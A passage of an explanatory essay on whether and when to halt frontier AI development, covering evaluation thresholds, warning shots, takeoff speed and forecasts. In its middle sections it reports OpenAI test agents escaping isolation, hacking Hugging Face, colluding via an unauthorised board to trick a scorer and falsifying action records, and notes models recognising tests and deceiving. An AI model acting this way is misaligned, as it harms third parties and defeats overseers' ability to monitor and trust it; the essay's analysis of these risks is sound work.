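The post proposes a plainer rule, which is to halt when METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours. Reaching that from the twelve-hour horizon of March 2026 would take nearly five doublings, or about 21 months at the pace of 2025. The rule is an improvement because anyone can check a number. But to measure a two-month horizon, testers would need tasks that take skilled people months, and METR's tasks were already too easy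 for models with a twelve-hour horizon.

Anthropic's threshold for the same danger is lower. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic would reach it if a model could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI helped double the pace of progress. The company may also act when it only expects a doubling. That avoids much of the delay in OpenAI's rule, but it relies on forecasts that outsiders mostly can't see.

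### Why a test can miss a dangerous ability

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it if the tester didn't elicit its best performance. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Allowing several attempts matters most where an attacker can fail many times before succeeding.

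Models also improve after testing, as people give them better tools and train them further. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw the model when a new technique makes it dangerous. A passing result for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 would have been out of date within a month, once further training had turned the model into R1. OpenAI's answer is to retest models after significant changes. If the weights are going to be public, its testers are also supposed to try fine-tuning the model themselves, but they can only use methods that exist at the time.

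A third problem is that tests become less informative once models pass them. A model that can't do an easy version of a dangerous task almost certainly can't do the hard version, but when a model passes the easy version, testers have to judge whether it could do the hard one too. Anthropic reached this point by February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

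Companies can respond by arguing that their safeguards make a model safe, rather than that the model is too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before they continue it. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as advocates of a halt want. But OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

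Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This probably matters less for low capability thresholds than for high ones, since a model needs considerable skill to mislead a careful tester. That is a reason to set the threshold for halting low, though current models may already have reached a threshold that is low enough to avoid the problem.

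All of these errors make a model look weaker than it is. Tests also sometimes make a model look stronger than it is, for example when it passes a written test of laboratory knowledge but would be little help in a laboratory. Those mistakes waste money and time, but a company can correct them later.

The public also learns the results late. METR's review of Anthropic's August report came out on 5 November but described the situation on 15 July. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its research threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it probably hadn't. METR calculated that Anthropic's figures implied AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The threshold was 2, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to detect a 1.5% difference. If progress had doubled in speed, the sixteen weeks before the public heard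 about it brought as much progress as 32 weeks at the old rate.

### What companies did when models reached the thresholds

Test results led OpenAI to pause some of its work in August 2026. On 6 August, it concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold.

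This is good evidence against the view that companies will ignore their own tests. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure, which is how a buffer is supposed to work. But on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described the stronger safeguards OpenAI planned to release it with. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

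But another model from the same summer broke into outside systems during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI went further in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), attributed the decision to poor results in alignment tests, including more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. So test results can lead a company to withhold a product it had planned to release. However, these tests measured the model's behaviour, and a model can behave badly without being powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, or behave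 well in every test and be extremely powerful. OpenAI also stopped only a release, not the development of stronger models, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

Anthropic next said it had met its research threshold, in a securities filing on 10 November. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Eight days earlier, it had added to the same document an admission that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. The admission gives MIRI a strong example of a company passing a line without noticing.

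Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Zinner lists the planned responses as closer records of important development work, AI monitoring for threats from staff and AI systems, security research and more thorough alignment tests. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that at the end of the month Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models to let safety and security measures catch up. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a kind of if-then commitment but is not triggered by any test result.

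In both cases the "if" condition was met, and the response was more safeguards. That may be the right response to a model that is good at hacking, but it would be a poor response to one that could take over, and companies under commercial pressure would be deciding which kind they had. Amodei's proposals for legislation would partly address this. They include outside evaluators who work inside companies with an employee's access, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law could also require a halt. The events of 2026 are therefore a stronger argument against leaving the decision to companies than against using tests.

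### How large an error would justify a halt now?

Testing errors matter only in relation to how far away the danger is and how long it takes to stop. Measure everything in months of progress at the current pace. Let D be the distance from what the tests show today to the danger threshold, E the amount by which the tests understate the models, and R the time between an alarm and an effective stop. Waiting for the alarm can work only if

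D > E + R.

The known errors give a rough value for E. Epoch AI's index is uncertain by about three points each way, which is less than three months of progress at 14 points a year. Additional training can reveal abilities that the test missed, and R1's seven-point gain over V3 equals six months of progress at the same pace. If both errors make the model look less capable than it is, E is about nine months.

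R depends on how well governments have prepared. If they start negotiating only after the alarm and need two years, R is 24 months and D has to exceed 33 months. If they already have the inspectors, chip tracking and legal powers, they might stop training within two months, and D has to exceed 11 months. Faster progress raises both thresholds, because models improve more during the response. At twice the current pace, a two-year response allows as much progress as 48 months would at the current pace.

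Someone who thinks the danger could be two years away should therefore favour a halt now, even if the tests are perfect, unless governments can act in much less than two years. Someone confident that the danger is at least five years away would reach the same conclusion only if the tests could be off by three years, and none of the known errors is nearly that large. But the known errors are for tests of general ability. If nobody has written a test for a particular dangerous skill, there is no measured error to allow for.

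Nobody knows D either, so better tests alone won't settle the argument with MIRI. They could remove at most the nine months that come from E. Preparing in advance the means to stop would remove 22 months, so a government that prefers to wait has more to gain from that preparation than from improving the tests.

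## Would visible accidents give warning in time?

Many people who would rather wait than immediately halt AI scaling expect a warning shot, an accident short of catastrophe, to make it clearer than a test result would when to stop.

Waiting for a warning shot makes sense only if warning shots occur, at least one comes before AI crosses the danger threshold, and governments respond to it adequately. Someone might think the first is 95% likely, the second is 70% likely given the first, and the third is 40% likely given both. Multiplying these gives the plan only about a 27% chance of working, even though they think a warning shot is almost certain.

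Each of the last two claims also makes the other less likely. An early accident would probably involve a fairly weak system and do little damage, so governments could ignore it. An accident bad enough to force a halt would probably require a stronger system, leaving less time before superintelligence.

### The smoke-filled room

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment on why people ignore danger. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Five of the eight groups did not react or report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors feigning apathy responded only 10% of the time.

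Yudkowsky concluded that the students held back because they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It does so even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door.

AI has no agreed signal that it is time to act. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists feats that people once proposed as signs that general AI was near, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. AI has now done them all, and people never widely agreed on what any of them meant. Yudkowsky's essay adds that even leading scientists often think a technology is decades away when it is five years away. One reader objected that AI has had the opposite problem, because experts have predicted for well over ten years that it would arrive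 within ten. That objection is fair, but it is another reason not to rely on experts to say when to act.

A better reply, also from a reader, is that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Governments could likewise agree in advance that a certain event will trigger a halt, and rehearse their response.

The essay was mainly an answer to researchers who wanted to put off alignment work until general AI looked close. Its argument applies less well to accidents, because an AI that attacks someone, unlike a program that wins at Go, leaves a victim and usually leads to an investigation and headlines.

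### Warnings help people who are ready for them

In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so AI may do nothing unmistakably alarming while it is still weak enough to be safe. They also expect that a hostile superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that people survive would come from a much weaker system. People could easily draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that bad people were the real problem and that the companies must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics.

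Their main evidence about governments is COVID-19. Experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or more infectious. The pandemic may have started in a laboratory, and banning the riskiest research would have had little downside, but in August 2025 that research was still going on, largely unrestricted. This is good evidence that a disaster alone does not lead governments to adopt the obvious policy. But nobody has established where the virus came from, and governments can act more easily when the cause of a disaster is clear.

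Yudkowsky and Soares give the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of a strong response. Iraq's government had little to do with the attacks, but some US officials already wanted to overthrow it and took the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if people in government had prepared for it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues similarly that a warning works on individuals who already know what it would confirm and can see what to do next.

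*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), which favours an immediate halt, says that an effective warning event has to come in time and be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People also have to blame AI for it and turn against AI development, and a workable policy has to be ready.

How vivid an attack seems to the public has little to do with how technically serious it is. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, did no physical damage, but it caused queues for petrol and the White House got involved. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was more sophisticated and cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours, but made little lasting impression outside the security world. According to the post, even an AI-made pandemic would probably not lead to a halt, because investigators might never prove that AI was involved and people would want AI's help in fighting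 the disease.

### The argument for waiting

A worldwide halt is an extreme measure, and until a serious accident happens, the case for it rests largely on theory. If warning shots are likely, governments can wait for real evidence, at some risk, and avoid a halt they may not need. Once an AI has attacked someone, the danger is no longer speculative, and people tend to resist things they see as hostile. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves open.

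This argument is reasonable, and uncertainty about whether warnings will come does not refute it. But waiting is safe only if the warning comes early enough and governments act on it. Even then, a warning would bring political will but would not solve alignment. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, a scare that leads to two years of caution might be enough. If it is very hard, the world would need a much longer halt, but a frightened public might still settle for two years.

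### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The accidents discussed so far were mostly hypothetical, but a real one occurred in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could hack, using versions with weaker safeguards than its public products. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Without any human directing them to, they got around both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

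*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results of an outside inquiry. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but their agreement with the company did not cover the quality of its safeguards or of its own investigation.

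According to Greenblatt's summary, in about a week roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Some also tried to falsify records of their actions, mainly to fool the scorer. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI later found that those that joined had misunderstood the scorer, so the attack did not improve their results.

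The agents were cheating on a test, not trying to seize power, but the scale of the incident surprised even the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. She says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though this is an expert's impression and there is no measure to check it against.

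Smaller warnings had come first. An OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day, about eight weeks after its staff first noticed forbidden activity.

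### From disclosure to lawsuit

OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July. It also argued that models good at hacking could help defenders find weaknesses first, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". Both may be right about computer security, but Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted this kind of response, in which people treat an AI accident as a reason for more AI.

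A week later, AI company employees published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. On 4 August, the leading companies met officials at the White House and accepted a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the framework.

On 18 August OpenAI announced its two-week pause in some training, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI was also reacting to Astra's hacking ability, so it's hard to say how much the Hugging Face incident contributed to the pause. Under the new rules, staff who receive a serious alert must pause the training run unless they can show within 30 minutes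 that the alert is false. OpenAI expected the security measures to add about 20% to the compute needed for parts of its training.

Fifteen states also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI published its full account and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

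OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 44 days after the disclosure. Around the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The main federal response came on 29 September, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and board oversight, and leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the accord makes industry self-regulation the federal government's response to the recent safety failures. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

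The July attack influenced one clause of the safety pact, in which the companies promised to work to keep their AI from hacking other systems in unintended ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reported a September poll in which 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. Without an earlier poll asking the same question, nobody can tell how much of that support was due to the attack.

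California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and is therefore a public nuisance (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A win for California could produce binding limits on OpenAI alone.

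By early December no government had halted frontier training. The slower pace that some companies had adopted was voluntary.

### Proof of warning or proof of inaction?

People who would wait can point out that this warning came while humans could still contain the AI. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing what was behind it. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. It also said that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it had by then improved its monitors using hindsight from the investigation. There were other warnings too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving,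 and Axios reported that Anthropic's models had also breached real systems during tests. People who would wait can argue that better security was a proportionate response to an attack that did limited damage, and that a worldwide halt would have been excessive.

Advocates of an early halt see the same events as proof that warnings do not stop development. The developer had said that AI was responsible, so nobody could dispute it, and MIRI had already published a draft treaty. Governments still chose voluntary promises, and OpenAI released a more capable model within seven weeks.

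If the agents had kept their access after people discovered them, or if OpenAI had resumed the same tests with no new safeguards, it would be hard to argue that warnings come while there is still time to use them. If the United States had halted frontier training even for a few months, or had passed a law requiring a halt after the next such attack, the claim that warnings do not stop development would have been wrong. None of this happened, so both claims still stand. They are compatible because one is about when warnings come and the other is about what governments do with them.

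The evidence on timing is weaker than it looks, because these agents were hardly trying to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden if they had focused on fooling human investigators, and doubts that another warning this clear will come before it is too late. The evidence on governments is also incomplete, because a government that dismissed a contained break-in might still act after an attack that killed people. Relying on that, however, means assuming that such an attack would come before the danger threshold.

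OpenAI began stopping the affected tests on the day its alarm went off, but governments had imposed no binding limit after four and a half months. In late August, Cotra forecast that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, and more than half of that time has now passed.

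## How does takeoff speed change where to stop?

If AI takes ten years to go from roughly human level to superintelligence, a delay like the one since the Hugging Face attack may do little harm. If it takes ten months, a similar delay after the next alarm would use up almost half of that time.

### Jumps and speed are separate

People use "fast takeoff" for two different properties. A takeoff is discontinuous if capability jumps above its earlier trend. It is fast if little calendar time passes between AI that alarms people and superintelligence.

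Sudden jumps in capability and fast takeoff can each occur without the other. The first reasoning models jumped about a year ahead of the trend in September 2024, and no takeoff followed. Capability could also rise smoothly from human level to superintelligence in ten months.

Sudden jumps in capability and fast progress call for different precautions. A model may jump from clearly safe to dangerous with nothing in between for tests to measure, so a government that fears jumps has to stop some margin below the capability it considers dangerous. Fast progress leaves institutions too little time to respond even when every test works, so a government that fears it has to prepare early or stop early.

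AI Impacts, a research project, summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano proposed a test based on the world economy instead. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double. Christiano guessed that the two doublings would come years apart, so his "slow" takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition.

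World output is a poor warning sign, though. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually yet have no major effect on the economy until just before transforming it. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output, and that part doubles every year while the rest of the economy grows at 3%. After four years, the AI part is sixteen times larger, but the whole economy has grown by only 27%.

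### What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He concluded that somebody will build slightly worse AI before incredibly powerful AI, and that the slightly worse AI will already transform the economy and the military balance.

Yudkowsky wrote a long reply in 2021, and the two then debated online. Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, partly because of regulation. He said that designing a vaccine already took about a day but getting permission to sell it took years, so smarter AI would not speed up the economy much until it was smart enough to get around governments.

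Yudkowsky also denied that having most of a technology brings a proportionate share of its effects. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano replied that such leaps happen in fields where little money has been spent. He said that DeepMind's Go program leapt ahead when a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and that the AI industry would have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI was near takeoff. He accepted that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if investment rose tenfold in a year.

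For a halt, the most important part of the exchange is about what happens once AI speeds up AI research. Yudkowsky thought AI that was mediocre at improving itself might precede AI that was great at it by a month, or possibly an hour. Christiano, the leading advocate of the gradual takeoff view, described a point at which people and AI together make progress twice as fast as before, allowing for every real bottleneck. It might then take six months for AI to double the pace again, then three months, and so on. The series 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … sums to 12 months, so even this gradual takeoff could be over within a year of that point. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore disagreed much more about whether the world would see a takeoff coming than about whether its last stretch would be short.

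Christiano has been more accurate than Yudkowsky on continuity. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with a large effect on the speed of coding well before superintelligence, and that is roughly what happened. AI has also contributed moderately to AI research for much longer than a month. But Yudkowsky may be right about the economy. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, world output will not have doubled over a four-year period beforehand, so even a smooth takeoff will count as fast by Christiano's own test.

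### The arithmetic of AI-run research

Whether AI-run research speeds up or slows down depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software lets a company run more and better AI researchers on the same chips. But easy discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more research than the last.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r = 2, the total has to grow by a factor of only 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, to double efficiency once. The next doubling therefore needs 1.41 times as much research as the last one did. The AI researchers are now twice as productive, so they finish it in 1.41/2, or 71%, of the time. In general, each doubling takes

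2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Above r = 1 progress accelerates, and below r = 1 it slows down. The table assumes that AI does all the research, that the supply of chips is fixed and that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 59 months | 27 years |
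| 1 | the same | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 24 months | 38 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 17 months | 20 months |

With r = 2, even an endless series of doublings would finish in about 20 months. Real software can't improve forever, so r has to fall eventually, but nobody knows whether it would fall before or after superintelligence. All four rows describe smooth curves, without jumps.

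To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles, r is about 1.6. If the number of researchers also triples, r is 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, makes this comparison and finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1. It concludes that the first AI that can fully automate AI development could lead to far more advanced systems within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. However, the estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, the same doubling of researchers gives an r of 3.3.

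The length of the first doubling matters as much as r does. If automated researchers complete the first doubling in one month instead of six, every figure in the table shrinks to a sixth. Even at r = 0.7, where progress keeps slowing, five doublings would then take only ten months. An r below 1 therefore rules out runaway acceleration, but not a takeoff too fast for governments to respond to.

### What chips and experiments hold back

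AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Better software produces more researchers without producing more chips.

A simple way to include this is to assume that labour and experiments matter equally, so that research output rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the AI researchers' productivity then multiplies output by 1.41 instead of 2, and the length of each doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1/2). Progress accelerates only if r is above 2. At r = 1.2, which gave acceleration in the table, each doubling now takes 26% longer than the last. A training run also takes weeks or months, no matter how capable its designers are.

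Experiments that use fewer resources, or better choices about which to run, would loosen the limit, so this calculation may underestimate AI progress. But it shows how much depends on an assumption that nobody has tested with fully automated research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. They took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

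Scores on the main published measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. The choice of baseline also matters because it starts six months before the first reasoning models, and METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as a possible source of error.

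METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders have to take a lot of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also notes that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The r model starts when AI does all the research, so METR measured the approach to that point, not the takeoff itself.

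Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Suppose 60% of progress normally comes from better software and 40% from more training compute. To double the total while compute grows as before, software has to contribute 160 percentage points instead of 60, or 2.7 times as much. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour has to rise by the square of that, about sevenfold. Cotra raises this to very roughly tenfold to account for easy ideas running out.

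Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits. Other company figures are less useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in the year, estimated that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering sped up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times.

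The company was also more definite in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible.

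In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Forethought's Tom Davidson considers what this evidence implies about r by examining each link in the loop. Gains on the capability index produced much more research labour than he had expected. The evidence on the next link, from labour to research output, is weaker. A doubled pace without faster compute growth is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps when chips are scarce, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that scarce chips would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

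That seems about right, but the moderate view is still worrying. If chips capped progress at five times the old rate, a government that took two years to respond would face ten years' worth of progress.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would choose having only its AI researchers over having only the world's best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. As recently as July, group member Daniel Kokotajlo had put the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

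Several of their methods gave a date in 2027. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of the year, as does extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out. Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by now, the speedup they infer from METR's result.

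The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all of them start from data about one company. The full model's probability of a speed-up that large by November had also been less than 4%, even on its most aggressive settings. Discarding the simulations that failed doesn't fix whatever made the model wrong, which Lifland and colleagues say they could not identify.

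Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait, and in a debate on 27 November gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

The gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates the disagreement about the next few years. Full automation is a harder milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, and a median doesn't show how likely a forecaster thinks the earlier dates are. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. That is well below the 35–65% before 2028, but it is not small for something that might be irreversible.

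### How much time a government needs

A government has to detect the danger, agree on a response with other states and enforce it. Detection might take four months, about the lag before the public heard that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed their research threshold. If a halt negotiated from scratch takes another two years, the whole process takes 28 months. Preparing the halt in advance could cut those two years to two months, for a total of six months.

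| Takeoff | Time available | Starting from scratch (28 months) | Prepared (6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's month | 1 month | Too late | Too late |
| r = 0.7, first doubling in one month | 10 months for five doublings | Too late | In time |
| Christiano's series | 12 months | Too late | In time |
| r = 2, first doubling in six months | 20 months | Too late | In time |
| r = 0.7, first doubling in six months | 59 months for five doublings | In time | In time |

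These figures are generous estimates of how long governments would have to act. They count from the earliest alarming moment to the end of the series, although people could lose control well before the end.

They also show where a government would have to stop. If r = 2, about seven months remain after three doublings and about five after four. A prepared government could let AI take over AI research, watch three doublings and still stop in time, with only a month to spare. An unprepared one would have to start responding nearly eight months before AI took over the research. Takeoff speed and preparation together can therefore move the latest safe time to start responding by almost two years.

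A government that waited to find out which kind of takeoff it faced might not find out in time. The second doubling takes a little over four months if r = 2 and about eight if r = 0.7. Someone who could time both doublings exactly would know after ten months, with ten more to go, but nobody can time them that precisely. Even with unusual access to one company, METR produced estimates of the speed-up that ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

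Slow forecasts do not remove the problem either. An unprepared government that started work on a halt today would have it in force around April 2029. Erdil's estimate gives a one-in-five chance that this would be too late.

A halt can also make a later takeoff faster. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused for some time to let AI speed up AI research and then changed their minds. Kokotajlo similarly worries that if a deal broke down after years of building data centres, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times the compute. In the simple model, ten times as many chips for both AI researchers and their experiments would cut the 20-month takeoff to two months, too short even for a prepared government. Plan A, the proposal for a late halt that Kokotajlo helped write, would therefore have the parties destroy the data centres built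 since the deal if the deal collapsed. An early halt must also address this problem, and a cap on training runs alone does not.

### Does speed change the outcome?

Yudkowsky and Soares say takeoff speed does not change where to stop, although it affects how soon people must act. Their argument, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They compare AI to bacteria that double every hour and take a day or two to become visible in a dish, then cover it within hours.

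Elsewhere Yudkowsky gives the example of a city raising a dragon. Whether it matures in a day or a decade, people have to control the adult using lessons from a hatchling that could never have burned the city down. He imagines 24 things changing between the safe and dangerous stages. Careful people notice 12 early and foresee another 6, which still leaves 6 to go wrong.

The weak point is that the number of problems left over should depend on how long people have to look. If they have a 75% chance of finding each problem, independently of the others, their chance of finding all 24 is about 0.1%. That rises to 29% if the chance for each problem is 95%, and to 79% if it is 99%. So extra years could change the outcome a great deal if people use them well and the problems can be found beforehand.

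Yudkowsky and Soares's claim makes most sense if alignment takes far longer than any plausible takeoff. If alignment needs fifty years, a one-month takeoff and a three-year takeoff are both far too short. Kokotajlo is less pessimistic. He considers three months absurdly short and doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a huge number of trustworthy AI researchers could do it in a few years. On his view, the speed of takeoff may determine whether people survive.

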